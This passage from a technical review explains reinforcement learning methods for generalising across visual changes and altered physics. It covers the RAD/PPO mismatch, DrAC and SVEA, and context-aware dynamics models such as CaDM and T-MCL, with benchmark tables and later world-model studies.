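Raileanu and colleagues argue that RAD is mathematically unsound when combined with PPO. PPO uses each batch of experience for several updates, so it has to account for how much the policy has changed since it collected the batch. It does this with a ratio of probabilities for the action a that the agent took on seeing image s:

ratio = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

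Before the first update, the two policies are identical and the ratio must be 1. RAD puts an altered image f(s) into the top half:

ratio = π_new(a | f(s)) / π_old(a | s)

Suppose the policy gives "jump" a probability of 0.8 on the original image but 0.2 on a recoloured copy. The ratio is then 0.25, although the policy hasn't changed. PPO limits the effect of ratios outside a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, so it can discard useful updates or give them the wrong weight. Using the altered image in both the numerator and the denominator doesn't solve the problem, because the agent chose its action after seeing the original. This objection doesn't seem to apply to network randomization, where the agent chooses its actions from the altered image.

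Their alternative, DrAC, calculates PPO's usual objective on clean images only. It uses the altered copies in two penalties:

J = J_PPO − 0.1 × (G_π + G_V)

G_π measures how much the action probabilities differ between the altered and clean images. G_V is the squared difference between the critic's estimates of the return for the two images. These penalties serve the same purpose as the feature-matching loss in network randomization.

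Raileanu and colleagues tested the methods on all 16 Procgen games, with ten runs per game and 200 training levels. With plain PPO's test score set at 100, DrAC averaged 138.1, RAD 131.3 and network randomization 78.0. Relative performance varied widely between games. Network randomization had the best test score on CoinRun, 9.3 compared with 8.5 for plain PPO, but scored 0.6 on BigFish, where plain PPO scored 4.0.

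The comparison gave RAD and DrAC an advantage because the researchers chose, for each game, the augmentation that worked best on the test levels, while network randomization used settings tuned for CoinRun. They also used an improved version of crop. The 7-point difference between DrAC and RAD is smaller than the standard deviation of either score, so the theoretical flaw often had little effect in practice. It mattered more with strong alterations. With grayscale or random convolution on three of the games, RAD fell well below plain PPO, while DrAC matched or beat PPO.

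Another version of DrAC chooses the augmentation during training. It favours whichever one has recently led to the highest returns, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. This version averaged 139.7 without using the test levels to choose the augmentation. But it relies on returns from the training levels, which can't measure the benefit of preparing for a change that those levels don't contain.

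SAC has a different problem, because augmentation makes its critic's training target vary at random. The target is the reward plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next observation, which RAD also alters. For example, with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the critic might estimate 30 for the next image under one recolouring and 60 under another. The target for the same experience would then be 30.7 or 60.4, depending on which recolouring is drawn. Hansen and colleagues found that such variation makes training unstable, and that a large share of altered images can make the task itself too hard to learn.

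Their remedy, SVEA, computes the target from the clean next image, trains the critic on equal parts clean and altered images, and trains the policy on clean images only. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to push a cube to a mark. With small shifts alone, it succeeded 76% of the time in training and 26% in altered surroundings. Adding random convolution with the simple procedure reduced these rates to 13% and 12%, whereas SVEA with random convolution reached 72% and 48%. The simple procedure is therefore adequate for small shifts, but strong augmentations require changes to the algorithm.

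The simple procedure can fail almost completely for vision-language-action models. When Grooten and Vanschoren gave altered images to both the policy and the critic, one model's average success under unfamiliar visual conditions was 0.1%, compared with 73.9% after PPO training without augmentation. They think the altered images caused PPO to limit too many of its updates, much like the problem Raileanu and colleagues described. Altering only the critic's images raised success to 81.7%. In that setup, the policy benefits from augmentation only through the critic's better estimates of which actions worked.

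### How far the field still relies on augmentation

Augmentation is now a routine part of learning from images. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling* credits RAD with pioneering its broad use in reinforcement learning. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that augmentation helps networks stay able to learn as training goes on, a benefit the 2020 RAD paper didn't measure. *Now You See That* (2026), on teaching humanoid robots to walk from camera images, calls augmentation a "fundamental technique" and recommends imitating the real faults of depth cameras, such as noise that varies with distance.

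Researchers increasingly combine augmentation with other methods or replace it. *Now You See That* presents additional training objectives as essential for generalization. *VIGOR* (2026) describes agents that need less augmentation because they use frozen image networks pretrained on large datasets. The alterations have also become more realistic. In *Augmentron*, Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026) generate new surroundings for recorded robot demonstrations and keep them consistent across cameras and over time. Replacing half of the real training data with the altered demonstrations improved success on three physical tasks when unfamiliar objects or work surfaces were present.

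A benchmark shows most clearly that faster learning and generalization differ. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to solve a sliding puzzle whose tiles are pieces of a photograph. Its version of RAD sometimes turned the image grey and then shuffled its colour channels. With five training photographs, plain SAC needed 910,000 steps to reach 80% success and RAD needed 420,000. Several more elaborate methods were slower than plain SAC.

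The results were mixed on recoloured or otherwise altered versions of the training photographs. After training on one photograph, RAD solved 62% of puzzles and plain SAC solved 45%, but after training on five, RAD solved 42% and SAC solved 58%. On entirely new photographs, every method tested had a success rate near zero, even after training on as many as 100 photographs. Changing a picture's colours gives an agent no practice at assembling an unfamiliar picture.

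## Context-aware dynamics models: recognising changed physics from recent experience

The context-aware dynamics model (CaDM), which Lee and colleagues published in 2020, uses the agent's last few movements to infer how the environment currently behaves, and the agent then plans with that information. Altered images and randomly scaled inputs, by contrast, give an agent no information about how the physics has changed.

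### Why a planning agent fails when forces change

SAC and PPO learn a policy directly, whereas a model-based agent learns a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The agent uses the model to predict where many sequences of actions would lead, and chooses one with a high predicted reward. Model-based agents generally need less experience than SAC or PPO.

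A simplified version of CartPole shows why their plans fail when forces change. Suppose the cart and pole together weigh 1 kilogram, each push lasts 0.02 seconds, and we ignore the pole's swing. A push of 10 newtons changes the cart's speed by 10 × 0.02 / 1 = 0.2 metres per second, and a push of 17 newtons changes it by 0.34. The state contains the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation, but not the force of a push. A model trained on forces from 5 to 15 newtons therefore does best, on average, by predicting a change of about 0.2. If the force is 17 newtons, ten pushes to the right leave the cart moving at 3.4 metres per second, but the model predicts 2.0, so a plan based on that prediction will overshoot.

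The agent's recent experience contains the missing information. When the agent pushed right, the speed rose by 0.34, so the force must be about 17.

### How the method works

CaDM has a separate network, the context encoder, for this inference. It takes the last 5 or 10 actions and the change in state that followed each one, and turns them into a context vector of 10 numbers:

zₜ = g(Δsₜ₋ₖ, aₜ₋ₖ, …, Δsₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

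Here g is the encoder, Δs is a change in state, a is an action and k is the number of past steps. Lee and colleagues found that changes in state worked better than the states themselves. In the example, a rise of 0.34 indicates the same force whatever the cart's speed was before the push.

A forward model f then predicts the next state from the current state, the action and the context vector. During training, a backward model b uses the same vector to predict the previous state from the next one. The joint loss is:

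L = L_forward + β × L_backward

L_forward = average over the next M steps of −log f(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, zₜ)

L_backward = average over the next M steps of −log b(sᵢ | sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ, zₜ)

Each term is small when the model gives a high probability to the state that actually occurred. In the simplest version of CaDM, minimising these terms means minimising the squared prediction error. M is 5 or 10, and β, the weight of the backward term, is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Training adjusts all three networks together and needs no labels for mass or force. Because the same context vector is used to predict several future steps, encoding what stays constant over those steps, such as the strength of a push, helps reduce the loss.

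The backward term also trains the encoder to capture the physics. If the cart is moving at 0.34 after a push to the right, the backward model can infer that it was at rest only if the context vector indicates the force. Lee and colleagues hoped this would keep the encoder from fitting too narrowly to the forward dynamics in its training data. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the full loss gave better results under extreme changes than forward prediction alone.

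The planner uses only the forward model. On the robot tasks, it draws 200 candidate sequences of actions, predicts 30 steps ahead for each and scores the results. It then draws new candidates close to the best ones and repeats. On CartPole and Pendulum (a task in which the agent swings a rod upright), it simply tries 1,000 random sequences. The agent takes one action, observes the result, updates the context vector and plans again. The networks' weights stay fixed throughout, so the tests are zero-shot.

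### Large gains on one robot, small ones on others

Lee and colleagues drew new physical parameters at the start of each episode, from one range for training and from values outside it for testing. CartPole agents trained with forces from 5 to 15. The moderate test used forces of 3, 3.5, 16.5 and 17, and the extreme test went down to 2 and up to 18. For HalfCheetah, they multiplied body mass and joint damping by 0.75 to 1.25 in training, by 0.4 to 0.5 or 1.5 to 1.6 in the moderate test, and by 0.2 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 1.8 in the extreme test.

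They added CaDM to several existing methods. The strongest was an ensemble of five dynamics models, which reduces the effect of any single model's errors. The table shows average returns with standard deviations over five runs. CrippledHalfCheetah has one disabled joint motor, and SlimHumanoid is a human-shaped runner. Pendulum returns are negative, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Task | Conditions | Ensemble | Ensemble with CaDM |
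|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Training | 4347.1 ± 300.9 | 8264.0 ± 1374.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Moderate | 2019.6 ± 274.8 | 7087.2 ± 1495.6 |
| HalfCheetah | Extreme | 1422.3 ± 162.8 | 4661.8 ± 783.9 |
| CrippledHalfCheetah | Moderate | 1916.5 ± 328.2 | 2618.7 ± 647.1 |
| CrippledHalfCheetah | Extreme | 1227.6 ± 35.2 | 1294.2 ± 214.9 |
| SlimHumanoid | Moderate | 758.6 ± 528.8 | 903.7 ± 343.9 |
| SlimHumanoid | Extreme | 810.4 ± 363.4 | 814.5 ± 274.8 |
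| CartPole | Moderate | 171.3 ± 18.5 | 187.3 ± 11.2 |
| CartPole | Extreme | 142.9 ± 23.6 | 149.4 ± 26.2 |
| Pendulum | Moderate | −985.7 ± 64.2 | −705.5 ± 41.7 |
| Pendulum | Extreme | −1221.1 ± 31.0 | −1098.4 ± 47.1 |

The HalfCheetah result is impressive, but CaDM also nearly doubled the return in the training conditions, which varied too, so part of the gain in the tests comes from a better agent overall. In the moderate test, the agent with CaDM kept 86% of its training return, compared with 46% for the plain ensemble. In the extreme test, it still scored far higher, but its generalization gap was larger, at about 3,600 points compared with 2,900.

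The spreads overlap too much for the results to establish any benefit on SlimHumanoid, or on CrippledHalfCheetah in the extreme test. The paper also reports large gains on Ant, a four-legged robot, but its table of parameters puts the "moderate" Ant conditions further from training than the "extreme" ones. The two labels may be swapped in the table, since all the methods scored lower in the "extreme" test, but the Ant scores are poor evidence of how performance changes with distance from training.

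Lee and colleagues tested whether a single dynamics model could take past observations as extra input instead of using a separate encoder. The extra input often worsened results. On HalfCheetah in the moderate test, it lowered the return from 1026.7 to 761.1, whereas CaDM raised it to 1556.1. On Pendulum, the extra input made even the training results much worse.

The researchers also gave the context vector to a PPO agent, which doesn't plan. This agent had the highest average return in both HalfCheetah tests, though its returns varied widely. On CartPole, plain PPO already scored 199.1 out of 200 in the moderate test, which left almost no room for improvement. In the extreme test on Pendulum, a rival method that first probes the environment with a separate policy scored −256.7 ± 26.4, better than CaDM's −426.4 ± 227.0.

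Lee and colleagues found direct evidence that the encoder captures physics. They plotted context vectors from CartPole runs with different push forces, and the vectors formed clearly separate groups, while the raw states were scattered. Training on a wider range of conditions also improved CaDM's test results on CartPole but did not improve those of the same dynamics model without context.

### Several specialised predictors

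Some changes in physics are abrupt. If a four-legged robot loses the use of one leg, the same action takes it to quite different places depending on which leg failed. A model that averages over these cases may predict a position that no version of the robot would reach. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2020) extended CaDM to address this problem in *Trajectory-wise Multiple Choice Learning for Dynamics Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*.

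Their model, T-MCL, has a shared network with three output layers, or prediction heads, each of which makes its own prediction of the next state. For each sample of ten transitions from one trajectory, training computes the error of every head but updates only the most accurate one:

L = minimum over heads h of [ average of −log f_h(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, zᵢ) ]

The shared network and the context encoder learn from every sample. A head that happens to be slightly better on light robots is trained on more data from light robots, which improves it further. To give all heads a reasonable start, the researchers trained each one on all the data for the first three of ten rounds. At test time, the planner uses whichever head predicted the last ten steps most accurately.

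The heads did specialise, without any labels for the physics. The table shows the percentage of training trajectories that went to each head.

| Task | Changed parameter | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPoleSwingUp | Mass 0.25 | 95.3 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| CartPoleSwingUp | Mass 0.50 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| CartPoleSwingUp | Mass 1.50 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 99.8 |
| CartPoleSwingUp | Mass 2.50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
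| Pendulum | Length 0.50 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pendulum | Length 0.75 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Pendulum | Length 1.00 | 10.1 | 89.9 | 0.0 |
| Pendulum | Length 1.25 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Mass 0.25 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Mass 0.50 | 73.6 | 26.4 | 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Mass 1.50 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 95.9 |
| HalfCheetah | Mass 2.50 | 0.7 | 86.9 | 12.4 |

Similar conditions usually share a head, but dissimilar ones sometimes do too. On HalfCheetah, head 2 handled most of the heaviest robots and a quarter of the fairly light ones. The division also depends on the length of the sample. When Seo and colleagues chose the best head from a single transition on Hopper, a one-legged robot, every mass was split between the heads in nearly the same proportions.

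On CrippledAnt, agents trained with one of three legs disabled and were tested on walking with the fourth disabled. T-MCL's return was 3.5 times that of CaDM. On HalfCheetah with unseen masses, T-MCL scored 19,280.1 and the plain ensemble scored 2,223.9. CaDM did not consistently beat the ensemble in these experiments. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the small number of distinct training conditions (four or five masses or lengths in most tasks), which gives an encoder little to learn from. All results are averages over three runs.

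The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered on HalfCheetah. Adding several heads to the ensemble without the special loss didn't help, and averaging the heads' predictions was much worse than selecting one. Without the context vector, performance dropped steeply but stayed above the plain ensemble's. Three heads worked best; with more, the model split similar conditions between heads. A developer would therefore need to judge how many kinds of physics the training data contain. Seo and colleagues chose the number of heads by checking how cleanly trajectories divided between them, which doesn't require test results.

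They also warn that robustness to changed dynamics could make harmful robots more effective, such as drones loaded with explosives.

In *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020) aim to make a policy robust to changed physics without inferring the change. They pass the state through a noisy encoder and gradually raise a penalty on how much information gets through, so that the policy keeps only what it needs. With a well-chosen penalty, a simulated humanoid earned about 30% more reward under unseen masses and joint damping. They caution that the noise could occasionally make an agent act wrongly.

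### How far context inference reaches

CaDM and T-MCL rely on test conditions being related to training conditions. For example, pushes may be stronger at test time, but the encoder has been trained on weaker ones. *A Relational Intervention Approach for Unsupervised Dynamics Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same problem, in which the physics differ between training and testing but the states and actions stay the same. Much of the later research concerns world models, which are learned models that predict how a whole scene will develop, often from images.

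In *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) gave the true physical values to DreamerV3, an agent that trains its policy inside its own world model, and this improved zero-shot results. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) instead had the agent infer those values from recent experience, using an encoder trained to predict the next observation. In one task, the agent had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Training used gravity from 4.9 to 14.7 metres per second squared, while testing used values as low as 0.98 and as high as 19.6, along with string lengths outside the training range.

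Within the training range, every method scored between 0.92 and 0.95. Outside it, inferring the context raised the score from about 0.20 to 0.37 when the agent received positions and speeds, and from about 0.14 to 0.27 when it received images. The gain with images, 96.4%, is the largest in the paper, but the agent still did badly. On a walking task with milder changes, the comparable gain was 4.0%, to a score of 0.78. On the ball task outside the training range, agents that inferred the context scored higher than agents given the true values, perhaps because the latter relied too heavily on the numbers they saw in training.

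Researchers disagree about what a context vector should contain. CaDM trains its encoder to predict the full dynamics. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that, for an agent whose policy won't change at test time, the vector should hold only the information that policy needs.

The planners in CaDM and T-MCL also need the true reward function to score predicted states. DreamerV3 avoids this by learning to predict rewards, although those predictions can be wrong too.

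### The agent has to act first

At the start of an episode, CaDM has little or no experience to encode, so the agent acts before it knows the physics. It can't infer a stronger force, for example, until it has pushed something. Lee and colleagues also kept the physics fixed within each episode, so their experiments didn't cover changes such as a motor failing halfway through. After such a failure, the last 5 or 10 steps that CaDM encodes would at first mix old and new behaviour.

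The first actions also have to be informative. In *PhysiCalWorld*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) have a simulated robot interact with a scene before its task begins, often with random movements, and compress the recording into one vector that guides all later predictions. They stress that the robot must touch or move something, since otherwise the recording can't reveal the physics. They trained on 135 physical configurations and tested planning on unseen ones, with 75 tasks per environment. The table shows success rates for a standard world model with and without this vector.

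| Task | What varies | Standard model (%) | With context vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | Centre of mass | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| Moving an arm to a target | Joint damping | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| Bouncing a ball into a cup | Energy lost on impact | 44.0 | 80.0 |
| Sliding a puck to a target | Mass, friction and air drag | 26.7 | 56.0 |

The gains are largest where the robot has to release or strike an object and can't correct the object's path afterwards, which may make good predictions more important. On the puck task, an encoder trained with the true physical values as labels did better still, at 69.3%. Luo and colleagues assume that the physics stays the same after the exploration, and name changing conditions such as gusts of wind as future work.

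Encoders that keep updating during the task can partly handle such changes. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) re-estimates the context at every timestep, and reports that this helps a humanoid follow set motions under dynamics inside and outside its training range. *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics* (2026) uses the inferred context to adjust the equations of motion for a robot whose dynamics change, but doesn't forecast future changes, so the agent still finds out about a change only after it has happened. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises recent methods for treating context as static.

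### When the evidence is ignored, or isn't needed

A model may still predict the usual outcome when its encoder receives evidence of unusual physics. Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated collisions in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*. A model is shown one collision, which reveals how bouncy and heavy the objects are, and then predicts the motion from a different starting position. In one example, the collision followed a physical rule that was rare in training, but a strong existing method predicted motion closer to the common rule.

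Their remedy, RIFT, compares candidate rules from training and chooses the one with the lowest score:

score = misfit to the demonstration − τ × log(number of training examples)

If a common rule has 16 times as many examples as a rare one and τ is 1, the rare rule ranks above the common one only if its misfit is lower by more than log 16, or about 2.8. Setting τ to 0 removes the advantage of common rules, and developers can change τ without retraining the model. In two-dimensional scenes, RIFT's average position error was 0.09 metres, compared with 0.18 for the best competing method.

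Sometimes a model fails because the agent is somewhere new, even though the physics hasn't changed. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained models in one room of a grid world and tested them in others with the same rules of movement. Prediction errors rose when the input was the agent's position on the whole grid, but stayed much more stable when the input was the distance to nearby obstacles. A context encoder would have no new rule to detect in this case, so the better remedy is an input that doesn't depend on location, much like the state changes that CaDM's encoder receives.

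Some tests with varied physics don't measure context inference either. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, calculated how much the best possible one-step prediction would improve if it included the hidden physical parameters. In a grid world with a hidden wind, the improvement was 0.871 on their scale when they counted all interior positions and all winds equally. It was only 0.077 in the positions that a randomly moving agent reached, because the wind had blown the agent towards one side and its position already indicated the wind's direction. When the researchers moved the agent to a random place every two steps, the figure rose to 0.723.

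A small gain from a context encoder can therefore mean that the current state already contained most of the information. This might explain some of CaDM's weaker results, but Smirnov and colleagues didn't analyse those tasks. They also measured only one-step predictions, whereas CaDM plans 30 steps ahead.
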